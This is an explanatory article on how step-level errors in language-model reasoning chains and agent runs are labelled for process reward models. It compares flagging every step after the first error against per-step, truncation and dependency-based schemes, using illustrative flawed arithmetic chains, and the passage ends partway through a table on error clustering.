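# Flagging everything after the first error in multi-step AI outputs

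## What is being checked, and why look for the first error?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually works through a hard problem by writing out steps that build on one another until it reaches an answer. When the reasoning goes wrong, a person or another model may need to find out where. A common strategy is to look for the first wrong step and treat it and everything after it as wrong. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that a mistake makes every later step wrong.

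### Chains, agent runs and the things that check them

A chain is the ordered sequence of written reasoning steps from problem to answer. A step is whatever unit the checker judges on its own, and its boundaries are partly a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) ended a step at every full stop and semicolon, which produces much smaller steps.

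A problem from the labelling screen that Lightman and colleagues built makes a convenient example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? (It is 14.) Suppose a model writes the following, with a slip added here for illustration:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
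4. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.
6. The numerator is 7.

The first error is in step 4, since 2 times 7 is 14. The steps after the first error, here steps 5 and 6, are called the tail. A language model writes a fragment at a time, each based on the text already there, so it works from the wrong equation when it writes step 5. Step 5 applies valid algebra to that equation, and deciding whether to call such a step wrong is the awkward part of checking a chain.

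An agent run is the record of a model as it thinks, takes an action such as calling a search tool or editing a file, observes the result, and decides what to do next. A wrong step is harder to define here than in mathematics, where a line either follows or doesn't. For example, a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and that checkers have to estimate it from how the run eventually turns out.

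People still look for the first error in agent runs. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test set for checkers of tool-using agents, includes instructions for a language model to find the first incorrect step. A step counts as incorrect if the agent picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong parameters, replies wrongly to the user, skips a required milestone, or reaches one out of order. This works because those tasks come with a list of milestones, which many real tasks lack.

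A verifier is any model or person that judges whether steps are correct, such as a physicist or a second language model instructed to criticise. The process reward model (PRM) is a much-studied kind of verifier that researchers train to give each step a correctness score. The older outcome reward model is trained only on whether whole solutions came out right. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution, so one very low probability makes the whole score low. When the PRM used this score to choose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. An outcome reward model and a majority vote among the attempts both did worse.

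### Why not just check the answer?

Checking only the final answer takes far less work than checking every step, when there is a known answer to compare it with. But it doesn't show which step went wrong, and it misses wrong steps that still lead to a right answer.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of grade-school arithmetic solutions that reach the right answer despite a reasoning error. In a problem about a leaking boat, the model calculates that the boat took on 1.6 litres of water, then gives 16 as its final answer, which is correct. In the best earlier work the researchers compare against, 14.0% of right-answer solutions contained a reasoning error, compared with 3.4% for their own best system. These figures are noisy. Two raters agreed on 87% of the right-answer solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which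 corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. The paper prints five solutions marked as faulty, but the researchers consider one of them fine because the annotator had objected to a blank line.

Hidden errors seem to become more common as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers that open Qwen and Llama models gave to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those on its hardest, olympiad-level set.

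Stronger models still make false steps in solutions with right answers, though these errors may matter less. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step. The argument for the answer failed in only two of those 24. The others had errors in side remarks, in attempts that the model repaired or was only exploring, or in calculations where the error happened not to change the answer. Someone who only wants the answer can accept nearly all of these errors, but they may matter to someone who wants to rely on the reasoning or learn from it.

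For the same experiment, Yeadon and colleagues calculated the score of a hypothetical checker that ignores the working and flags a solution exactly when its final answer is wrong. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions it flags and the share of clean ones it passes, is 0.888. When the eight language models in the study had to judge the working without seeing the reference answer, the best scored 0.844. But the hypothetical checker misses all 24 solutions that reach the right answer despite a false step, and it can't locate an error in any solution.

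### Two ways to treat the steps

So the steps are worth checking. The flag-all-after rule marks the first detected error and every later step as wrong. Per-step verification gives each step its own verdict, including those after the first error.

On the fraction problem, the rule marks steps 4, 5 and 6 wrong. A per-step verifier that checks only whether each line follows from the previous ones marks only step 4 wrong. Per-step verifiers can also use a stricter standard. The annotation guide of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test set of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as correct if it merely restates where the reasoning stands, and as incorrect if it treats an earlier error as fact and uses it to move towards a conclusion. Step 5 is wrong by that standard, but the annotator has to look at the step to find this out.

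The flag-all-after rule has no settled name, and "all-after-error labelling" would describe it equally well. Researchers who use it usually describe it in a single sentence in an appendix or methods section, which is probably one reason it is easy to confuse with similar rules.

### Where the focus on the first error came from

The rule already appears in 2022 work by Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They showed annotators a word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the model would have to undo before it could reach the right solution. The researchers then labeled every step before the major mistake "correct" and that step and all later ones "incorrect". With one judgment per solution, they got 9,856 step labels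 from 1,560 solutions.

Uesato and colleagues defined the label after each step as indicating whether the steps *so far* were correct. This is prefix correctness, a judgment on the whole chain up to that point. Under that definition, every step after the first error is labeled "incorrect". In the fraction problem, step 5 gets that label because steps 1 to 5 contain an error, and step 6 gets it because steps 1 to 6 do. The label on step 5 doesn't show whether step 5 is wrong by itself, so anyone who reads it as a verdict on the individual step is misreading it.

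A year later, work from OpenAI made first-error labels standard. Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and released the result as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They collected it in two phases. In the first, labellers compared several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it supplied only about 5% of the data. In the second, labellers got complete solutions, mostly ones that looked convincing but had a wrong final answer, and stopped at the first negative step, so any later steps went unlabelled.

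One of the two reasons Lightman and colleagues gave for stopping at the first error was that it kept the comparison between training on steps and training on outcomes straightforward. For a correct solution, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right. For an incorrect one, both indicate that there is a mistake, and step labels also show where it is. Labeling the steps after the first error would have given step-based training even more of an information advantage, making it harder to interpret if it performed better.

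Their other reason was the amount of work involved. In a domain with no easy answer to look up, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to read it until a mistake turns up. Recording the position of that first mistake then takes little more work than recording that the solution is wrong.

These are reasons of experimental design and budget. Neither implies that the later steps are wrong.

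Asking annotators for the first error takes little work, but they don't always agree on where it is. After removing unreliable annotators, Uesato and colleagues measured 92% agreement on the first incorrect step of grade-school solutions. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, although they agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error at all. Yeadon and colleagues still kept the first false step as their target because they expected judgments about which step was most responsible for the final answer to be even less reliable.

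### Unlabelled is not the same as wrong

Later researchers added a third reason: correctness is hard to define for steps after the first error. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) gives this as its reason for labelling only up to and including the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the position of the first error as the standard training label and gives a similar reason in a footnote.

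There is some evidence that steps after the first error are hard to judge. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of its authors checked about 700 steps of simple logic and arithmetic, and the vast majority of their disagreements were about steps after an initial error. The team then adopted a "strict truncation policy", keeping the steps up to and including the first error and discarding the rest. This first-error truncation is close to what the PRM800K labellers did in the second phase. It leaves later steps unjudged, whereas the flag-all-after rule marks them all as errors.

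On the fraction problem the three treatments come out like this:

| Step | Flag all after | First-error truncation | Per-step, judged by whether it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | correct | correct | correct |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | no label | correct |
| 6 | wrong | no label | correct |

The same piece of work can be counted as having three wrong steps out of six, one out of four, or one out of six. The difference also affects training. A PRM that learns from the first column is trained on step 5 as an example of a bad step, while one that learns from the second has no such examples and must extrapolate when it later scores a step like it.

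The literature often conflates these schemes. *AutoPRM* (2024) cites both the OpenAI and the DeepMind work for its PRM baselines, but marks the steps after the first significant error "incorrect", which only the DeepMind scheme does. In the abstract of *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025), who are interested in models that correct themselves, say that earlier methods assume all steps after the first error are incorrect. In the introduction, they say that earlier methods, including that of Lightman and colleagues, use only the steps up to the first error. Only the description in the introduction fits PRM800K.

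*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues for the third reason, that individual correctness becomes ill-defined after an error, and Zheng and colleagues cite them for a similar point. The point may well be a good one, but Lightman and colleagues didn't give it as a reason for stopping at the first error.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) treats this more candidly. Its proof counts every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, but the paper acknowledges that a later step need not depend on all the earlier ones, and that how to label such steps is a matter of "inductive bias", meaning what one chooses to build into the learner. That seems right. PRM800K can't be used to defend the choice, because in the phase that produced about 95% of its labels, the labellers stopped at the first error and did not label the steps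 after it.

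## How does flagging everything after the first error work?

To apply the flag-all-after rule, a checker needs to know only one thing about a chain, which is the position of its first error. The procedure is short:

1. Split the output into steps, numbered 1 to n.
2. Find the first error and call its position t. If there is no error, label every step correct and stop.
3. Label step i correct if i is less than t, and wrong if i is at least t.
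4. Return the labels.

An eight-step chain has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of right and wrong steps. The rule can return only nine of them, one for each possible position of the first error and one for a chain with no error.

Here is an invented example that is a little messier than the fraction problem. A customer buys twelve boxes of 8 pens at 1.50 per pen, and 5 notebooks at 4 each, with 10% off the total. What is the bill? A model writes:

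1. There are 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. The pens cost 96 × 1.50 = 134.
3. The notebooks cost 5 × 4 = 20.
4. The total is 134 + 20 = 154.
5. The discount is 10% of 154, which is 15.40.
6. Checking the pens again, 96 × 1.50 is 144.
7. So the total is 144 + 20 = 164.
8. With 10% off, the bill is 147.60.

The first error is in step 2, where the pens should cost 144. Step 6 repairs it, and the final answer is right. The rule flags steps 2 to 8, seven steps in all.

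The steps in this chain are numbered, but real outputs often have to be split into steps first. Zheng and colleagues found that some models put blank lines everywhere and others hardly used them, so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model add new ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) treated every sentence as a step, which produced 2,030 steps from 13 chains. Only 1,171 of those steps contained a checkable claim. The rest were remarks like "This seems reasonable". The flag-all-after rule marks such a remark wrong if it comes after the first error, though it's unclear what being wrong would mean for a remark like that. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) avoided the splitting problem by having the model write one complete thought at a time.

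### Finding the error from PRM scores

A PRM scores each step, and the first step that scores below a threshold becomes t. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* gives 0.5 as the usual threshold, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same value. If no step scores below the threshold, the whole chain passes.

Suppose a PRM gives the eight steps of the pens solution scores of 0.97, 0.22, 0.94, 0.41, 0.48, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.95. The first score below 0.5 belongs to step 2, so t is 2. The rule ignores the six scores after it, four of which are high. Whether this discards useful information depends on how the PRM learned to score. If its training data stopped at the first error, the 0.93 for step 7 may not mean much.

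It also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses prefix correctness, under which the true labels can switch from correct to wrong only once and never switch back. A PRM's scores can still dip and recover, as they do here. Flagging every step from the first low score onward ensures that the predicted labels also switch at most once.

Some of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested gave scores on no fixed scale, so the researchers picked the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) compares thresholds by how often the predicted error position, t, matches the true one, comes before it or comes after it. The paper uses t to reward a model for the steps before the error. An early t is harmless for that purpose because the rewarded steps are still correct, but a late t rewards mistakes. When the flag-all-after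 rule is used to label steps, an early t also causes problems because it puts false alarms on correct steps, so a threshold that suits one use may not suit the other.

### Asking a model for the position

A general-purpose language model can also read the whole chain and report where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues numbered the paragraphs from 0 and had models return the number of the earliest wrong one, or −1 if they found no error. The right answer for the pens solution would be 1. The researchers asked most of the open models eight times and took the most common answer. In their 2024 tests, the best of these prompted models outscored the PRMs.

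The answer depends heavily on what the prompt counts as an error. Under the prompt in *OPV* (2025), a step counts as correct if a later step accurately corrects it. A model that follows this instruction should return −1 for the pens solution, because step 6 corrects step 2. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses nearly the opposite instruction, which is to label a step incorrect if later reasoning had to correct a flaw in it. By that standard, step 2 is wrong, and the flag-all-after rule produces seven flags on the same chain instead of none.

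### Judging the steps one at a time

The model can instead judge each step separately, and t is then the earliest step it flags. In their physics study, Yeadon and colleagues showed the model the problem and the solution up to the current step, then asked whether that step was the first to introduce a genuine error. The model also gave a probability from 0 to 100. When the model judges step 2 of the pens solution, it can't see step 6, so the later repair can't influence the verdict.

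This takes a separate request for each step, although checking can stop at the first flag if only t is needed. A prompt in *GenPRM* (2025) gets a similar result from a single request by instructing the model to analyse a solution paragraph by paragraph and skip the rest once it finds an error, since later paragraphs may depend on that error. *AudioProcessBench* requires a verdict on every step and separately measures whether the model found the first wrong one. A full set of verdicts always gives a value for t, but can't be reconstructed from t alone.

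The earliest flagged step may not be the earliest wrong step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty in finding first errors, because a mistake may become visible only in a later step. A checker that doesn't redo the multiplication in step 2 might not detect a problem until step 6, where the cost of the pens changes from 134 to 144. With t at 6, the rule flags steps 6, 7 and 8, which are all correct, but doesn't flag step 2, which is wrong, or the two steps that used its result.

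### Sampling ways to finish the solution

In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed a way to find errors using only a known final answer and a lot of computing. The method cuts the chain off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and checks whether any attempt reaches the right answer. If none does, there is probably an error before the cut.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this at every step, with eight attempts each time. Under their "hard estimation", a step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Under "soft estimation", the step's score is the share of attempts that do.

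*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses a binary search to find the first error with fewer attempts. Suppose the pens solution had no recheck and ended at step 6 with a bill of 138.60. The search starts in the middle and samples attempts from the end of step 3. None gives 147.60, so the error is in steps 1 to 3. Attempts from the end of step 2 also fail, but some from the end of step 1 succeed, so step 2 is the first error. This search took three batches of attempts. A chain of 64 steps would take about six, compared with 64 if the method sampled after every step. In general, with M steps and k attempts per batch, the number of attempts grows as k log M instead of kM.

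Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels with this method. They note that the search assumes no false positives or negatives, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a prefix is correct but the problem is hard, and each of eight attempts to finish it has an independent 10% chance of success. All eight fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, and the search then looks for an error too early in the chain. If the prefix instead contains an error, and each attempt has a 10% chance of repairing it, at least one of the eight succeeds about 57% of the time, and the search moves past the error. Taking more samples makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

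The original pens solution shows the second problem. Its steps 3 to 8 continue from step 2 and reach the right answer. If any of the sampled attempts does the same, hard estimation counts step 2 as good. Zheng and colleagues similarly object that models often reach right answers despite errors. They add that the labels depend on which model finishes the solution and so may not transfer well to steps that other models write.

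### What to do with the tail

If the checker has correctly found the first error, at step t, there are four main ways to handle the later steps: flag them all, discard them, flag only those that depend on the error, or flag them until the error is repaired.

*Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a documentation page for the annotation tool Potato, describes two labeling modes. In the default, "first_error", the annotator clicks only the first incorrect step of an agent run. The software then marks that step and all later ones incorrect, and all earlier ones correct. The page recommends this mode for people who want fast labels and assume that an error is unrecoverable. In the alternative, "per_step", the annotator rates each step independently, with an optional neutral rating for steps that neither help nor hurt. That rating isn't available in "first_error" mode, so a harmless restatement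 after the error is marked incorrect.

The page describes the tool as based on PRM800K, but the default mode labels steps that most PRM800K labellers never judged. To follow PRM800K more closely, an annotator can use "per_step" with neutral ratings on, rate steps up to the first error and leave the rest blank. The software then stores the blanks as missing values, which PRM training can skip. With neutral ratings off, it stores them as 0.

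For their logic and arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues discard every step after the first wrong one. In their example, the model drops a pair of brackets in step 2. Steps 5 and 7 are valid operations on the resulting expression, but that expression is wrong. The researchers keep steps 1 and 2 and delete the rest. Each chain then contributes at most one wrong step, which is partly why wrong steps make up only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 0.2% of the logic steps. The team also kept only labels on which two checking methods agreed, which removed some wrong steps. Samanta and colleagues discard the first wrong step as well, so that the model can try again from the correct steps before it.

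Flagging only the dependent steps requires knowing which earlier steps each step uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) have a language model list each step's premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks each step for its own mistakes, judging its arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises. Finally, an algorithm follows the links between steps and marks any valid step with a wrong premise as an "accumulation error", their term for an inherited error.

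In the pens solution, step 4 uses the cost from step 2, and step 5 uses the total from step 4, so both inherit the error. Step 3 uses neither. Step 6 mentions the same quantity as step 2 but recalculates it from the number of pens in step 1, so it doesn't depend on the wrong result.

The links between steps and their premises can be wrong. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises, and 86% of the premises it listed were real. On competition problems, those figures fell to 90% and 69%. A missing link can leave an inherited error unflagged, and a false one can cause a sound step to be flagged.

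Whether a step that inherits an error counts as wrong depends on the definition used. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tells its annotators to mark a step incorrect if it relies in any way on an incorrect earlier step, even when its own calculation is right. ReasonDiag, an error-finding tool by Chen and colleagues, judges the step itself separately from the premises it depends on. It shows a step that looks correct in green and adds a red outline if the step depends on a wrong premise. This seems the most useful display for a person, since it shows both where the mistake happened and where it spread. But the outlines depend on the tool's error flags, and in a test on the 13 chains, only about 31% of the flagged steps were really wrong.

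The remaining option is to start flagging at the first error and stop when the model repairs it. Yang and colleagues use rules of this kind, which count a step as correct if it fixes the earlier mistake or starts a sound new approach. Their rules don't clearly cover step 3 of the pens solution, which neither builds on the error nor repairs it. A simpler version that flags every step until the repair would flag step 3.

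One of Zhao and colleagues' automatic checks would produce the same pattern. After each step, they had the model write out what remained of the original expression, and a program tested whether its value was still right. After step 3, the pens calculation would still contain 134, so step 3 would fail the test even though it has nothing to do with the pens. Step 6 would pass because it restores the correct value.

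### The pens solution under each treatment

| Step | Flag all | Discard the tail | Flag dependent steps | Flag until a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 96 pens | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. Pens cost 134 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3. Notebooks cost 20 | wrong | no label | correct | wrong |
| 4. Total 154 | wrong | no label | wrong | wrong |
| 5. Discount 15.40 | wrong | no label | wrong | wrong |
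| 6. Pens cost 144 | wrong | no label | correct | correct |
| 7. Total 164 | wrong | no label | correct | correct |
| 8. Bill 147.60 | wrong | no label | correct | correct |
| Number of flags | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Only step 2 makes a mistake of its own, and steps 4 and 5 inherit it. Of the seven flags from the flag-all-after rule, three are right if inherited errors count, and one if they don't. Flagging until the repair does better because it gives the same number of right flags out of only four. Discarding the tail gives a single flag that is right by either standard, but it leaves six of the eight steps unjudged, including the final answer.

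All seven flags correctly show that an error occurred at or before the flagged step, but anyone who thinks the flag on step 8 means that step itself is wrong will reject a correct bill.

Most of the false alarms here come from the repair. In the version that stops at 138.60 after six steps, the rule flags steps 2 to 6. If inherited errors count as errors, four of those five flags are right, and the only false alarm is on the notebooks step.

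## What does the rule assume about later steps?

The flag-all-after rule flags step 8 of the pens solution. If the flag means that steps 1 to 8 contain an error, it is true by definition. If it means that step 8 itself is wrong, it relies on the assumption that every step after a mistake is also wrong, which is false here.

### Labels that can switch only once

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* gives a formal definition of prefix correctness. A prefix is the question plus the first t steps of the chain. Its label y(t) is 1 if those steps contain a logical error and 0 if they don't. It follows that, for every t,

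y(t + 1) ≥ y(t).

Each longer prefix of a chain contains everything in the shorter ones, including any error, so the label can go from 0 (no error) to 1 (error) but never back. This property is called monotonicity. The label of the whole chain is the largest of its prefix labels, so a single bad step gives the whole chain a label of 1.

Every step after the first error is labeled 1, whether it is brilliant, irrelevant or nonsense. So if a checker finds the true first error, the flag-all-after rule labels every prefix correctly.

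The paper labels prefixes instead of steps on the grounds that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. This reason is less convincing, because the paper's own test for an erroneous step gives a clear answer for the later steps of the pens solution. It counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what precedes it. "The notebooks cost 20" passes because it is true and follows from the problem, while "The total is 154" fails because it is false, even though the addition is right.

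Many people, though, would want to mark the addition correct. Zheng and colleagues call the correctness of such steps "ambiguous or debatable", which seems more accurate than "ill-defined". In their example, a step gives x = 2 when it should be 3, and later steps apply valid algebra to the wrong number. Zhao and colleagues describe the choice as between a step's local correctness and its contribution to the final answer.

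A step is locally correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps it uses, taking those steps as given. A step has an inherited error if it is locally correct but uses a step that is wrong or that itself has an inherited error. Steps 4 and 5 of the pens solution have inherited errors.

Counting inherited errors as errors doesn't change where the first error is, because a step can only inherit an error from an earlier step. In a prompt for finding the first incorrect step, *Hard2Verify* counts steps based on earlier errors as incorrect, but the right answer would be the same if it didn't. Two researchers can therefore agree on the position of the first error and still disagree about how to label every step after it.

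### Training on prefix labels

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses this definition to train a PRM without step labels. Its method, LCA ("learnable credit assignment"), learns only from whether each solution's final answer is right. It assumes that a solution has at least one bad prefix if its final answer is wrong and none if it is right.

LCA scores a solution by taking a weighted average of the error probabilities of all its prefixes. A prefix with error probability p gets a weight proportional to e^(p/α), so a smaller α gives more influence to the highest probabilities. The researchers also tried using only the highest probability, but this failed, partly because of monotonicity. The last prefix contains every error in the solution, so the PRM could do well in training by judging that prefix alone. The PRM's error probabilities stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply.

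On ProcessBench, which tests how well a method finds the first error, LCA had an average F1 score of 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. F1 combines accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one. The next best method that learned from final answers averaged 38.1, although it beat LCA on the two hardest sets of problems. With a smaller Llama model, the averages were 37.6 and 30.9. According to the paper, PRMs trained on human step labels still do better.

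In one of its examples, the task is to find the least possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. Step 3 of the solution uses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which aren't distinct. Step 4 adds them and gives 14 as the answer. The PRM's error probabilities for the four steps are 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94.

The addition in step 4 is right, and so is the answer, since 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14. The 0.94 is right as a judgment of steps 1 to 4 together, but it would be badly wrong as a judgment of the addition or the answer alone.

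### What has to be true if each flag describes one step

If we take each flag to mean that the step is wrong because of the first error, four things must be true of the chain for the flags to be correct.

**Every later step depends on the error.** This condition fails when a solution has an independent branch, such as the notebooks step in the pens solution. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) assumes that errors after the first wrong step typically propagate from it. Even if they all do, some later steps may still be correct. The paper doesn't need the stronger claim that every later step depends on the error, because it excludes all later steps when testing how well confidence scores identify the first error.

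**The model never repairs the error.** Step 6 of the pens solution breaks this condition by recalculating the cost of the pens. Like *OPV*, *InT* (2026) handles repairs by redefining "error". Its prompt tells a model to find the first "critical error", which must disrupt the line of reasoning and must not be corrected or disputed later. But the checker then has to read the tail to find out whether a repair occurs, and much of the rule's appeal was that it required less reading.

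*The Weakest Link Tells It All* sets self-correction aside in its main text, but an appendix outlines a conceptual extension of the method to handle it. The extension would represent the reasoning as a graph that links each claim to the claims it follows from, delete whatever the model retracts, and have a PRM score what remains. A label could then go from 1 back to 0, because the new graph may no longer contain the error. Monotonicity therefore holds by definition only if retracted steps still count as part of the prefix.

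**There is only one source of error.** A second, independent error breaks this condition. The pens solution doesn't have one, but suppose step 8 took 10% off 164 and got 146.60 instead of 147.60. The flag on step 8 would still be right, but its cause would be unrelated to step 2. Nothing would distinguish this second mistake from the other flagged steps, and anyone who corrected only step 2 would still have a wrong bill.

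*ParaRecover* (2026), a test set for agents that use tools in parallel, deliberately includes such cases. Its harder level contains real runs in which an error spreads to later rounds or a new one appears. The test set also includes artificial cases, made by inserting more errors into the later steps of runs that were already flawed.

**The detected first error is the true one.** This fails if a checker misses an earlier mistake, for example by overlooking the multiplication error in step 2 of the pens solution and noticing a problem only at step 6. Prefix labels would then be wrong too, because steps 2 to 5 would get the label "correct" even though each of those prefixes contains an error.

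*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* therefore treats the first step a detector flags as suspicious as evidence in a search for the source, which may lie earlier. *CodeTracer* (2026) has human annotators do a similar search on failed runs of coding agents. They start from the failing test, find the step that produced the failure, and ask which earlier decision led to it. They repeat this until the earlier steps contain no error or the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

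### How benchmarks separate inherited errors from fresh ones

Some benchmark builders do label the steps after the first error, so they need rules for judging them. *AudioProcessBench* marks a later step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and calls that earlier error a "load-bearing premise". If a model wrongly reports a dog bark in a recording and then chooses an answer because of it, the choice also counts as an error. A step that corrects, contradicts or abandons the false claim counts as correct.

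An inherited error keeps the type of the original. If a model chooses an answer because of the imaginary bark, that step counts as an "existence error", the benchmark's term for a false claim about what is or isn't in the recording, even if the inference is fine. Someone can then count how many faulty steps stem from mishearing and how many from bad logic, which a single "wrong" label wouldn't allow. The benchmark's prompt for critic models also suggests slightly milder scores for inherited errors, about −0.6 to −0.8 when the original error gets −0.8 to −1.0.

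The annotation prompt applies a similar test to the original mistake, counting a false claim as an error only if a later step relies on it to derive the final answer or if it appears in the answer itself. A false aside that nothing uses gets the label "correct". The prompt describes this as the ProcessBench convention, but the definition Zheng and colleagues give counts an incorrect calculation as an error whether or not anything uses it.

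The two definitions can therefore place the first error at different steps. Even step 2 of the pens solution might pass under a strict reading of the audio rule, since the final bill of 147.60 doesn't depend on the wrong cost of 134.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LongDS-Bench*, set stricter conditions for blaming an earlier mistake. Their test covers long data-analysis sessions, averaging about 33 requests each, in which later requests build on earlier tables, definitions and results. The unit they judge is the agent's whole response to one request, so it is larger than a single action. They use the term "cascade error" for a response that is reasonable in itself but wrong because of something it inherited. Three conditions have to hold:

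- The response makes no obvious new mistake of its own.
- It actually uses a wrong earlier result, such as a faulty table or score.
- Correcting that earlier result would probably make the response correct, or close to it.

Under the instructions, an annotator who labels a cascade error has to identify the earlier task that produced the wrong result the agent carried forward. An error in an earlier task isn't enough to infer a cascade, and an empty or off-topic answer earlier in the session doesn't automatically count as the cause.

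In the pens solution, step 4 meets all three conditions. Its addition is correct, it uses the wrong cost from step 2, and with the right cost it would give the right total of 164. Step 3 fails the second condition, even though it comes right after a mistake.

A response can also inherit a wrong result and add a new mistake, in which case the new mistake becomes the main label and the cascade error is recorded alongside it. If the correct earlier result was available but the agent picked the wrong one, the label under the instructions is "state management error" instead. The flag-all-after rule gives all of these cases the same label.

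These distinctions take judgment, especially about what would have happened with a correct input. Xu and colleagues had the coding agent Codex label 3,207 wrong responses, then asked people to relabel 200 of them without seeing its choices. They agreed with Codex on the main error type 81.5% of the time. Agreement was 89% on another 200 cases, where people saw Codex's label and evidence first. The second set deliberately included borderline cases, so the different mix may partly explain the gap, but seeing a plausible label probably makes people more likely to accept it.

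*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach in labeling 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. After an error, annotators mark every later step that depends on it as wrong until the agent explicitly corrects the error or moves to an independent subtask. This is meant to reduce ambiguity and avoid crediting steps that build on a mistake.

The word "until", taken literally, causes a problem when an independent branch later rejoins the main calculation. In the pens solution, the notebooks step would end the run of wrong labels, but step 4 then adds the cost of the notebooks to the wrong cost of the pens. Annotators would presumably start marking steps as wrong again at that point, since step 4 depends on the error. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.1% of step labels across the collection, although they could also consult reference labels from three language models.

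### A false lemma and 40 sound steps

Someone checking a proof usually wants to know whether it establishes the theorem. If the proof relies on a false lemma in line 12, it is invalid from there on, even if the later algebra is sound, unless the author repairs or bypasses the lemma. Flagging every later line is a reasonable way to record this, as long as the reader takes each flag to mean that the argument up to that point contains an error. Lines that don't use the lemma may still be correct, and a mathematician repairing the proof would want to keep them.

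A developer trying to fix an agent needs to know which steps are faulty. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to prepare a sales report. It misreads a column heading in step 10 but never uses that column again, and the other steps are sound. The rule flags step 10 and all 40 steps after it. Those 40 flags add no information, because they follow automatically from the position of the first error. A developer who trusts them will look for faults in 40 sound steps.

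The case for lasting flags is stronger when an agent's mistake has lasting effects. Fan and colleagues give the examples of sending an erroneous email and deleting an essential file. No later action can change whether the agent sent the email, so a prefix label that stays at 1 describes the run accurately. But if the agent notices the mistake and sends an appropriate correction, their scheme gives the correction a positive label, while the flag-all-after rule would give it the same label as the original email.

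## How often do later steps go wrong after a first error?

Checking the rule's later flags requires labels for the steps after the first error, which many datasets lack. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide these labels for AI agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, which they call computer use, 565 on fixing real software issues, and 102 on analysing biological data. Every step in the first two groups is labelled, but the biology runs have only the position of the first mistake.

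A step counts as an error if it meets three conditions:

- It is a decision that changes something. Merely reading a file doesn't count.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It takes the task away from any path that could still solve it.

An agent that meets the third condition can still succeed if a later step offsets the error. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third person settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step the first mistake was in. At least for the science runs, the annotation screen also showed suggestions from language models, which may have raised the agreement.

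### Errors come in clusters

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
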